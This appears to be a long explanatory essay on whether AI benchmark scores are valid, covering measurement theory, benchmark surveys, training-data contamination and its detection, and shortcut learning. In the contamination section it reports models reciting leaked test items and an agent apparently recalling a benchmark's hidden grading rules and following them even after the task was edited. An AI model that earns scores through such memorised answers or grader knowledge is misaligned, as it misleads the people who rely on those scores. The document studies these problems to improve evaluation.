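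A more serious objection from supporters of the causal account is that many false explanations also predict correlated scores. Suppose models trained on more data have both better working memory and more memorised answers to reasoning tests. Their scores for reasoning and working memory would then rise together, as the theory predicts, even if the reasoning tests measured only recall. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with a network falls short of Borsboom's standard. But if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so failing to find them would count against the claim. Finding them is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on whether memorisation or model size would have produced the same pattern.

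Defenders of the argument-based account reply that most decisions don't depend on what reasoning is. A hospital choosing a model to check drug doses needs to know how often the model misses a dangerous dose, and it can test that directly. But Kane agreed that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them, so the network and argument-based accounts require much the same evidence for the claim "it can reason mathematically". The 90% score doesn't support that claim by itself on any of the three accounts.

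### Can a judgement be valid without being reliable?

In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), the education researcher Pamela Moss challenged the rule that validity requires reliability. Psychometricians usually estimate reliability by comparing independent, interchangeable observations, such as marks from several readers who haven't spoken to each other. Moss argued that this requirement favours standardised tasks over other good ways of judging people. Members of an academic hiring committee, for example, read a candidate's work as a whole, bring different expertise to it and argue about what it shows. Their early disagreements are part of the evidence. Moss accepted reliability as one way to support a judgement, but didn't think every judgement required it.

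Three mathematicians might separately mark a long proof written by a model and give it 9, 8 and 2 out of 10. The third has noticed a gap in the argument, and once the others see it, they agree that the proof fails. The original marks disagreed widely, and their average of 6.3 would have been a worse guide to the proof's correctness than the verdict the mathematicians reached through discussion.

The square-root limit still holds for numerical scores that contain random error, but Moss argues that sound assessment need not rely on such scores. A sceptic can still ask whether a second committee would reach the same verdict. If the verdict depended mostly on who was on the committee, the discussion would be a poor reason to trust it. Moss's challenge also has little bearing on benchmarks with fixed items and automatic grading, because their grading involves no discussion.

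### Can a benchmark measure "general" ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" cannot cover everything those terms imply, because any dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which people made it. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The Muppet Grover visits the museum, which is supposed to contain everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

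One of their cases is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Its creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down to eight or nine tasks, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. No theory of language understanding guided the selection. For example, the tasks didn't explore pragmatics, or how context affects what a speaker means. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

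The other case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs whose creators hoped to cover the whole world of objects. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that traced 45% of its images to the United States, 1% to China and 1.2% to India. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that 120 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition were dog breeds, which the organisers included to make the task harder. In Messick's terms, both benchmarks underrepresent the construct.

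Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks wouldn't fix this. They want benchmarks to test concrete tasks with a clear scope, and they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, for studying broader abilities. Their examples are good evidence that nobody should have read GLUE or ImageNet scores as measures of general ability, but they don't rule out every claim about a broad ability. A set of tests chosen to match a theory, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, would at least avoid the arbitrary selection that Raji and colleagues criticise.

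### The case for testing only a defined task

Benchmark makers could avoid the trouble that broad constructs cause by measuring success at a defined task instead. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted this approach in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, for instance, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had asked students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA gave researchers a fixed prediction problem and public data for building their systems, then judged the results on data the systems had not seen.

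Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what such a benchmark can support. Each item i has an input x_i and a correct answer y_i. The model's prediction is f(x_i), and ℓ measures how wrong it is. The score on n items is the average error:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

If the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table hold, this is a sound estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over unlimited items from the same source. A researcher can estimate how often a program misreads handwritten digits this way without a theory of reading.

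*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a study in which Gulshan and colleagues tested a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Compared with the judgements of ophthalmologists, the system caught most of the cases that needed referral and raised few false alarms. This is direct evidence for a specific and useful claim, but showing that the system would work well in a clinic requires evidence from clinical use.

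Even a well-designed benchmark can fail to support the conclusion people want to draw from it. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than guessing the average, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best score was 0.23 for whether a household had suffered material hardship and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off. The organisers had withheld the final answers, so these scores were fair estimates of how well the models predicted. Some researchers wondered whether life events are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that drawing this conclusion would require ruling out a shortage of data and missing information. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families revealed some of the missing information. One girl's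 grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about.

GraphCast, a neural network, beat a leading physics-based system on several measures in WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. But an energy company choosing between the two also needs to know how uncertain each forecast is, and GraphCast doesn't provide that. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the standard rankings can inform such a choice but can't settle it.

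For the mathematics test, "the model solves about 90% of problems like these" is a reasonable claim that doesn't require an account of reasoning. The claim still depends on the items being independent of the model, so leaked answers undermine even this narrow reading. Researchers also find it hard to limit themselves to such narrow claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it ironic that researchers have gone back to making claims about general capabilities, now citing benchmark scores as support.

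### Defining the capability first

Some users want to know about a capability, so a defined task is not enough for them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including what an observer should look for. The instrument is the set of procedures that produces the scores, and the measurements are the scores themselves.

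Mathematical ability shows why the second level is useful. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with people. They need different definitions of mathematical ability and probably different tests. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath starts from the contributions AI might make to mathematical research. Neither fully specifies the concept it measures, so high scores on the two could support quite different claims about "mathematical ability".

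Skipping the definition also leaves the people who label the data to supply their own. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test language models for stereotypes. Both define a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves what counted as one. Some might include a factually true generalisation about a group, and others might not.

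The framework separates disputes about whether a definition is right from disputes about whether a test matches it. Suppose a team defines demeaning text by a list of language patterns that leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Better labelling won't fix the omission, because the labellers would be applying an incomplete definition correctly. People from the groups concerned may spot it without knowing anything about machine learning, if someone has written the definition down.

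Wallach and colleagues say that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, which leaves room for quick, rough tests during development. To developers who object that existing benchmarks work well enough despite their flaws, they answer that "well enough" stops being acceptable as companies put AI systems to more real-world uses.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) begin with the claim instead of the concept. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this framework for general-purpose AI "claim-centred" and say it is close to their own. Freiesleben notes that it combines the argument-based account with nomological networks for the more complex constructs. This combination fits Kane's view that an argument about a theoretical construct must draw on a theory.

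### Tests designed for people

Psychologists have validated tests of reasoning, intelligence and personality for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that this validation doesn't carry over to models, so reusing the tests doesn't avoid the work of validation. Similarly, a heart monitor attached to a robot arm may read zero, but that reading doesn't have the meaning it would have for a person.

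Test makers choose items and interpret scores by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A simple model of how a person answers item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α_i is the item's baseline and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate α_i and λ_i from people's answers. If these values differ for language models, the same total score can mean something different. For example, long multiplication without paper may depend heavily on working memory in people, but hardly at all in a model that can run a calculator.

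Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues regard this as necessary for comparing people with models. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups.

Similar average scores don't show that a personality questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in people. Some questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages 3 if there are equal numbers of each. In one human sample, the averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like an ordinary person even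 though its answers didn't depend on the content of the questions. Sühr and colleagues report that some models answer in roughly this way.

A program can also get a high score on an ability test through its developers' intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper about designing tests for AI, notes that developers can study the puzzles in a human intelligence test, work out the general solution themselves and write it into the program. Professional exams leave out much of the job. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) quotes two critics who observed that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions.

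Human theories can still be useful for AI. Freiesleben would start from one and revise it as evidence comes in, and Sühr and colleagues accept that some traits of models may overlap with human ones. The narrow reading of a score also still holds, since a model that scores 90% on a school exam did answer 90% of the questions correctly. But what the exam board knows about pupils with that score, such as how they tend to do at university, doesn't automatically apply to the model.

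### How often do benchmark makers give evidence?

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including weak construct validity. The review is useful for identifying problems, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers began with well-cited critiques, followed the citations to others, and included only works whose main purpose was to point out problems.

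Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from the benchmarks instead. They took 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. Searching the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove papers that didn't introduce a benchmark, needed audio or video, or had another main purpose. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that human readers would have kept. Of the 522 papers left after this step, 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

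One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently. The table gives the main results and how closely the two reviewers agreed on those 46 papers.

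| What reviewers recorded | Share of papers | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| Definition contested (among papers that gave one) | 47.8% | 49% |
| Convenience sampling as the only method | 12.3% | 38% |
| Convenience sampling as part of the method | 27.0% | 38% |
| Artificial tasks, at least in part | 40.7% | 32% |
| Artificial tasks only | 28.5% | 32% |
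| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% | 80% |
| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |

Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever data is easy to obtain. An artificial task is one made for the test, such as answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. If 21.8% of the papers had no definition and 47.8% of the rest had a contested one, then about 59% of all the papers lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. A definition can be contested without being bad, since people disagree about what intelligence or harmlessness means, but readers need to know which meaning a paper uses.

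Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but their appendix shows that only 23 papers did so. The reviewers counted another 119 because they considered the benchmark itself realistic.

The review's own judgments were not very reliable. Two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined what it was measuring, which is less than the 66% or so expected if each had said "yes" to a random 78% of papers (0.78² + 0.22²). The double-checked sample is small, but the 78.2% is clearly a rough figure. Agreement was even lower on sampling and on how realistic the tasks were, partly because reviewers could choose several answers to those questions. The shares for statistical tests and human baselines are probably more reliable, because they depend on things a reader can look up in the paper.

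The review's data don't support a conclusion as strong as Branford and Kraft's, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". Reviewers judged the benchmark authors' claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. Their 93% agreement on this question was among the highest in the review. Companies and journalists may oversell the scores when they quote them later, but the review didn't study that.

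It also assessed what the papers reported, which can differ from how good the benchmarks are, since creators may leave a sound benchmark undefended or persuasively defend one with a faulty answer key. When checking whether the data came with extra labels such as difficulty, reviewers were instructed to count only what the paper described and not to open the dataset. Bean and colleagues looked more closely at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found no error analysis and recommended more protection against leaked items, but still judged it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They were less satisfied with treating success on such problems as evidence of "logical reasoning".

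The selection of papers also limits the results. The review left out company benchmarks that were not published at one of the six conferences, and studies that tested an existing benchmark's validity without introducing a new one. It also counted each paper once, regardless of how many developers used its benchmark. The 53.4% is therefore the share of these conference papers that offered some evidence of validity. The share of influential benchmarks that are valid could be higher or lower.

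## How does memorisation produce a stable but misleading score?

A model that has seen a benchmark's items during training can answer them correctly by remembering the answers. Suppose 200 of the 500 items in a mathematics benchmark have leaked into a model's training data, and the model solves 95% of those and 60% of the other 300.

| | Items | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 300 | 180 | 60% |
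| Leaked | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Whole benchmark | 500 | 370 | 74% |

The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 78%. Yet the model would solve only 60% of new problems of the same kind. The upward bias is

bias = share of items leaked × (success on leaked items − success on unseen items)

which here is 0.4 × (95 − 60), or 14 points. The number of items isn't in the formula. With 5,000 items and the same share leaked, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points, but the bias would still be 14.

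Rerunning the test doesn't remove the boost from memorisation either. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, store what it learned in training and stay the same from one run to the next. The same 200 items therefore get the same boost each time, so the boost is part of S in the equation X = C + S + E.

### How test material enters training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, and benchmark makers usually publish their items on the web. People copy the items to other sites and post worked solutions, and researchers quote items when discussing a test. A model can learn an answer from a solution or discussion even if the page rewords or omits the question.

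Training text written by other models can also contain test items. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a training set of 11 million arithmetic questions generated by OpenAI's models. The paper's own models were never trained directly on the test items of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the paper notes that GPT-3.5 might have seen those items during its training and reproduced some of them.

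Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data, but the developers of Olmo 3 publish theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the model's later training stages and a 1% sample of the web text and other material from the first stage. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although the developers had filtered the data. The developers have since fixed the error.

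Reworded copies were even more common. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if it posed the same task as a test item, posed a more general version of it, or gave away the key insight for solving it. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds because the set includes standard tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code is likely to contain.

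Contamination also affects benchmarks for AI agents, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives it as one reason for dropping that coding benchmark.

### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for leaks by splitting each test item into overlapping runs of words, often 13 words long, and removing any training document that shares a run with an item. TinyGSM first deleted numbers and punctuation, so that a copy with different numbers would still match. Only 22 of its 11 million questions shared a 13-word run with the GSM8K test set. The paper acknowledges that this method misses some other kinds of contamination.

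Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much filtering can miss by applying the filters that several developers had described, along with some standard alternatives, to the semantic duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The search for these duplicates used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then checked whether the closest matches were real duplicates. This method catches rewording, but it takes a lot of computation on a large body of text, and the model missed 30% of one type of partial CodeForces match in a check against human labels.

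Some benchmark makers put a marker, a long random string of characters, in every test file so that developers can discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can also give a model the start of the string and see whether it produces the rest, which it could hardly do by guessing. But a forum post that quotes one item will rarely include the marker, and anyone who converts the file to another format may strip it out. A model might also have learned the string from a page about the benchmark that contained no test items.

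### Testing what a model can reproduce

When the training data is secret, testers can check for memorisation by giving a model the first half of a test item and asking for the rest. A correct completion doesn't prove that the model memorised the item, because it may have worked out the rest from the first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a stricter test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it continue writing after its answer, and checked whether it produced other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options or context, and the correct answer all matched.

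In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a programming problem from HumanEval and then wrote out the next four with their official solutions. It also copied a misspelling of "example" from the original file. The table shows how much of two of the 20 tested benchmarks each model reproduced, and its average score across all 20 before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

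| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | GSM8K reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, which shows that its lead depends on items it can recite. This doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the adjusted score gives no credit for leaked items that a model could have solved anyway. In the example at the start of this section, marking the 200 leaked items wrong would leave 180 correct answers out of 500, or 36%, even though the model answers 60% of unseen items correctly.

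Dropping the leaked items from the test would give the right score, 180 out of 300 (60%), but only if the tester found all of them and the remaining items were as hard as the ones removed. If the tester found only half of the leaked items, the score would be 275 out of 400 (69%).

Completion tests can easily miss leaks, because a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question, or may have learned from a paraphrase. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ contains the same exercises as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and rewritten solutions, yet ERNIE's match rate on it was only 6.1%, probably because the model reproduced the older solutions.

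A model can also reproduce benchmark text without a leak. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that has seen one sentence of a pair can often write the other, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* doesn't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

Agents can also reveal memory of how a task is graded. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, an agent must harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The hidden grading program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges.

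They found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could guess some of the rules, such as those for choral music, which has conventional ranges. Guessing is a poor explanation for a result the paper cites from Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

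### Testing for the published order

A model that has memorised a test file may also have memorised the order of its items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a statistical test based on this idea for benchmarks whose items could equally well have come in any order. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the items many times and measures the probability of each new order. If the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more likely than any of the shuffles to receive the highest probability, so it would beat all of 999 random shuffles only once in 1,000 tries.

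This test limits the rate of false alarms, which the other methods can't do. It detected leaks in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, using 1,000 items that appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model tested except the base version of Google's Gemma.

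The test misses items that appeared in the training data separately, in a different order or reworded. It also needs the probabilities behind a model's output, which many companies don't reveal. If the published order follows a pattern, such as increasing difficulty, a model may give that order a higher probability even if it wasn't in the training data. A correct positive result also doesn't show how many points the leak added to the score.

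Every method has gaps, so disclosure by developers matters, but developers disclose little. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination, only one of which a private test set prevents, and finds no document that addresses all five. The two outside coders often disagreed about which types applied to a document, so the paper's detailed counts are uncertain.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

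Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores. If a model has memorised the old items, it should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Without help from language models, people wrote 2,108 problems that matched GSM8K in the number of steps required. Other people solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded problems with conflicting answers. After a further quality check, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's to form GSM1k.

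Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between the two tests is about 3 points, so the largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new test, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could do more than recall memorised answers. Microsoft's small Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

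Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had used a second model to grade its reasoning steps during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the solutions.

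GSM1k and GSM8K were matched unusually carefully, but the drops still have more than one possible cause. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k might be harder in a way the matching didn't cover, or that models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its items. The timed test with people makes the first explanation less likely, although problems equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

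### Altered items and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Researchers can also alter existing items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | 100 original problems | Average on the variants |
|---|---|---|
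| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was at the high end of the range for the variants. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also drew a much broader conclusion, that current language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

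The statistics don't support such a strong conclusion. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of almost 7 points, but the study's significance test treated the original scores as exact. Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Most models' scores dropped, which is suggestive, but the 25 results aren't independent because every model took the same 100 original problems. If the numbers in those problems happened to be easy, they would have raised every model's original score.

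There is evidence that the original questions were easier than the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, four of those eight changes were no longer significant. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. A model that understands a problem but multiplies large numbers badly will do worse on such variants even if it has never seen the originals.

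For two of the eight models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns. The other six may still have memorised something, since a test with only 100 templates can miss a moderate effect.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on such problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The problems from the original experiment were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant details, and GPT-5.5 checked whether a sensible reader might think they affected the answer.

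On all 945 problems, the score dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 whose added details were clearly irrelevant, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and not statistically significant. Many of the apparent failures were therefore reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. However, 117 problems may be too few to reveal a small drop, and a second model given the same check would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%.

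Newer models still lose points on some altered tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a rerun of MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks and updates the grading tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These large drops could have occurred because the models had memorised the original tasks, because they had practised on similar ones, or because the changes made the tasks harder.

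### Why exposure need not raise a score

When a model's score drops on a twin or altered test, the cause is uncertain because the testers don't control what the model was trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues controlled this by training models themselves. They used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, and wrote four reworded versions of each problem in one half of the set. They then trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, with and without the 500 reworded versions.

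| Gain over the same model trained without duplicates | Problems with reworded versions in training | Problems in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

A leak can therefore raise scores even on items that didn't leak. Suppose the model in the opening example would have solved only 50% of unseen items had it not read the leaked ones. Comparing leaked with unseen items would reveal a bias of 14 points and miss the other 10. Whether those 10 points are an error depends on what the score is claimed to measure. The model would solve 60% of new items from the same source, but reading the leaked items might not have made it any better at other kinds of mathematics.

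Spiesberger and colleagues meant the amount of duplication to be realistic, but they based it on the rate for MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Part of Olmo 3's gain on the other half is also because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

In other experiments, exposure didn't help. Exposure to reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed Olmo 3's score, and one combination of changes lowered it by more than 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the Llemma models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, although the models' developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A few copies may have little effect on a model trained on billions of words.

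Strong models also have less to gain from leaked items. If a model solves 95% of unseen items and every leaked one, a leak of 40% adds only 0.4 × (100 − 95), or 2 points, to its score. A twin test would probably miss this leak, but it would do little harm to the score. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the best models did equally well on both tests. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had protected only that model from contamination.

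### When memory is part of the capability

Some benchmarks test knowledge, which a model can only have by remembering it. If a model answers a trivia question correctly because it read the fact in an encyclopedia, the question has worked as intended. Leaked test questions are still a problem, because they are only a sample of the facts the benchmark is meant to cover. If 500 questions stand for a million facts, a model that has memorised those 500 answers may know few of the other facts. Testers can check for this by rewording the questions and by asking about other, equally obscure facts.

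Programming involves both memory and problem-solving. Programmers don't invent a new way to flatten a list each time, and a model that remembers one can be just as useful. A remembered answer is good evidence that the model can write common functions but poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may now want to train on every common task, so that models rarely face anything new. They accept this goal as legitimate, but say developers should then disclose that their test items are not separate from the training data. They also doubt that covering common tasks, however thoroughly, is equivalent to handling new ones.

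Training on reworded duplicates of test questions can also improve a model's score on a different test. Training Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises raised its score on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training it on exact copies raised its score on the copied MBPP exercises by 16.6 points but produced no gain on HumanEval.

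## How can a system earn a repeatable score by a shortcut?

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a test's items but fails on the wider range of cases the capability should cover. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. Once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

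A memorised answer helps only with items the system has seen, while a shortcut also works on new items from the same source. Developers have traditionally split one dataset at random into training and test sets. This catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, but it leaves the same accidental patterns in both sets. At least three rules fit both sets of star and moon pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three earn the same score, so testing on more pictures from that source can't reveal which one the network uses. In the equation X = C + S + E, the points a shortcut earns belong to S, the stable part of the score that doesn't come from the construct.

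Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They warn against assuming that a system that performs like a person solves the problem in the same way.

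### Judging an inference from one sentence

Some of the clearest early demonstrations of shortcuts come from natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by showing crowdworkers photo captions and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. They built MultiNLI similarly, from more varied texts.

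In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Most common label | Classifier without the premise |
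|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The crowdworkers' writing habits made the labels predictable. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or described people as sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out details, which made the sentence shorter. Neutral sentences tended to be longer because the writers added a reason or purpose. The example in the SNLI instructions contained some of the same patterns and may have encouraged them.

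Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that copied the classifier would have got every hard item wrong, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the full model used the premise.

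A shortcut can involve both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This rule correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly accepts the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

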